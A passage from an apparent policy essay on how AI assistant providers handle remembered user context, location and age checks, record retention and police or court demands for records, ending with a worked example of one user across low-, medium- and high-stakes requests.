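KC and colleagues want systems to store each fact with its context and restrict the fact's use in other contexts. They warn about memory systems that retrieve whatever seems relevant to the current request. A provider could follow this advice by saving "halal: recipes only" and blocking the setting in other tasks unless the user asks for it.

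New York's ban on using health and personal matters from earlier sessions would break the insurance chain at its second step, because the chatbot couldn't draw on the earlier conversation. But the ban also blocks the peanut allergy along with the cancer history, and it might even block a saved halal setting, since the statute doesn't define "matters personal to the user".

### When authorities demand the records

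Stored records can also reach the police. In 2022 police in Norfolk, Nebraska, served Meta with a search warrant for Facebook messages between a teenager and her mother. Meta handed over the messages, which showed the two discussing abortion pills. The mother later received a two-year prison sentence, and the daughter 90 days in jail. Meta said the warrant hadn't mentioned abortion. A provider may therefore hand over a record without knowing how sensitive it is.

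Location records can expose people who have done nothing wrong. In 2020 Google told Zachary McCoy, of Gainesville, Florida, that police wanted data from his account. He had used an app to track his bike rides, and the records showed him passing a burgled house three times within an hour. Police withdrew the demand after he hired a lawyer. Google announced in 2023 that it would move this kind of location history onto users' phones.

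A promise to delete can also fail. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. A court can't make a provider preserve a location it never recorded, so collecting less protects users better than promising to delete.

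### Proving compliance after deletion

If a provider deletes everything, it can't easily show a regulator that it followed the law. New York's SAFE rules show how much a regulator may want. According to Inside Privacy, platforms must keep the following for at least five years:

- the fact that they attempted an age check on a user
- the method that succeeded and the date
- the user's age status
- monthly totals for each method, such as how many users tried it and how many changed from adult to minor

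Social media platforms must keep test results and certifications for at least ten years. The chatbot law adopts the same permitted methods, but it is less clear whether chatbot operators must also keep the records.

Keeping records is compatible with deletion if the platform keeps only the outcome of the age check and deletes the selfie or passport image. But a log entry made for a 17-year-old in 2027 would still show, when she was 22, that she had used the service as a minor. Inside Privacy's list also includes "information collected for compliance with these requirements", which is vague enough that a nervous company might keep more. The chatbot law's exception for legal compliance could have a similar effect.

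A regulator can measure accuracy without users' evidence, because a testing company can run the method on volunteers whose ages it knows and publish the error rates. KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that certification reports should be complete and public so that others could verify them. Publication would also help address an objection from NetChoice, which notes that the companies and trade association praising the SAFE rules all profit from the services the rules require.

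For location rules, a provider could keep monthly counts of how many users declared a state, how many lookups conflicted with that declaration and how many people appealed. If a regulator also requires entries for individual users, the provider can store them apart from the conversations. But someone who complains months later about a wrong result can't inspect the evidence, because it has been deleted. She can take a new check, which is usually more useful to her than the old photo.

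### One user at three levels of stakes

The student from Ohio who rents an apartment in Michigan is now 22 and is spending a week in New York City. While there, she asks an AI assistant about her deposit, uses it for personal conversation, and tells it to play an online casino game for her.

| | Low: the deposit deadline | Medium: companion features | High: a casino bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact | Where the apartment is | Whether she is in New York, and whether she is an adult | Whether she is in a state that allows the game, and whether she is old enough |
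| Source | Her word | An IP lookup, then an age check if she wants the features | A licensed casino's checks |
| Grain | State | Yes or no for each fact | Exact position for the casino, "allowed" or "refused" for the assistant |
| Default | A short table of state deadlines | The restricted version | No bet |
| Retention | Nothing outside the conversation | Location until the session ends; "adult", the method and the date if the law requires a record | Nothing for the assistant; the casino keeps what its regulator requires |

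For the deposit, the assistant asks which state the apartment is in and uses her answer. It ignores her IP address, which would suggest New York, and her writing, which might suggest Ohio. If she refuses to answer, she can find her state in the table.

She says that she lives in Michigan, and the lookup returns New York. Both are correct, but New York's chatbot law applies to the personal conversation because she is in New York when it takes place. The provider turns off the restricted features and lets her either use the limited version for the week without revealing anything more or pass an age check that doesn't require a government document. If she chooses a selfie check, the checking company deletes the photo as soon as it has a result.

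Suppose instead that she is across the river in Newark, but her carrier's gateway makes her appear to be in New York. She tells the assistant that she is in New Jersey. New York's penalties give the provider a reason to want evidence beyond her statement, but it doesn't need her coordinates. Her phone can check its location and send only "not in New York".

Michigan allows online casino games and New York doesn't, so a user in New York could play illegally by claiming to be in Michigan. The assistant should leave the location check to a licensed casino, which already has to verify where its customers are. When the casino refuses her bet, the assistant learns only that it can't place the bet, and has no reason to store her location.

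Higher stakes call for stronger evidence about a user only when the main danger is that she will get the wrong rule. If she asks where she can legally obtain abortion pills, the record of the conversation may be the greater danger, since the question alone could interest the police. The assistant should then not look up her location. It should explain how state laws differ, apply a particular state's law only if she names the state, and offer to delete the conversation when she closes it.
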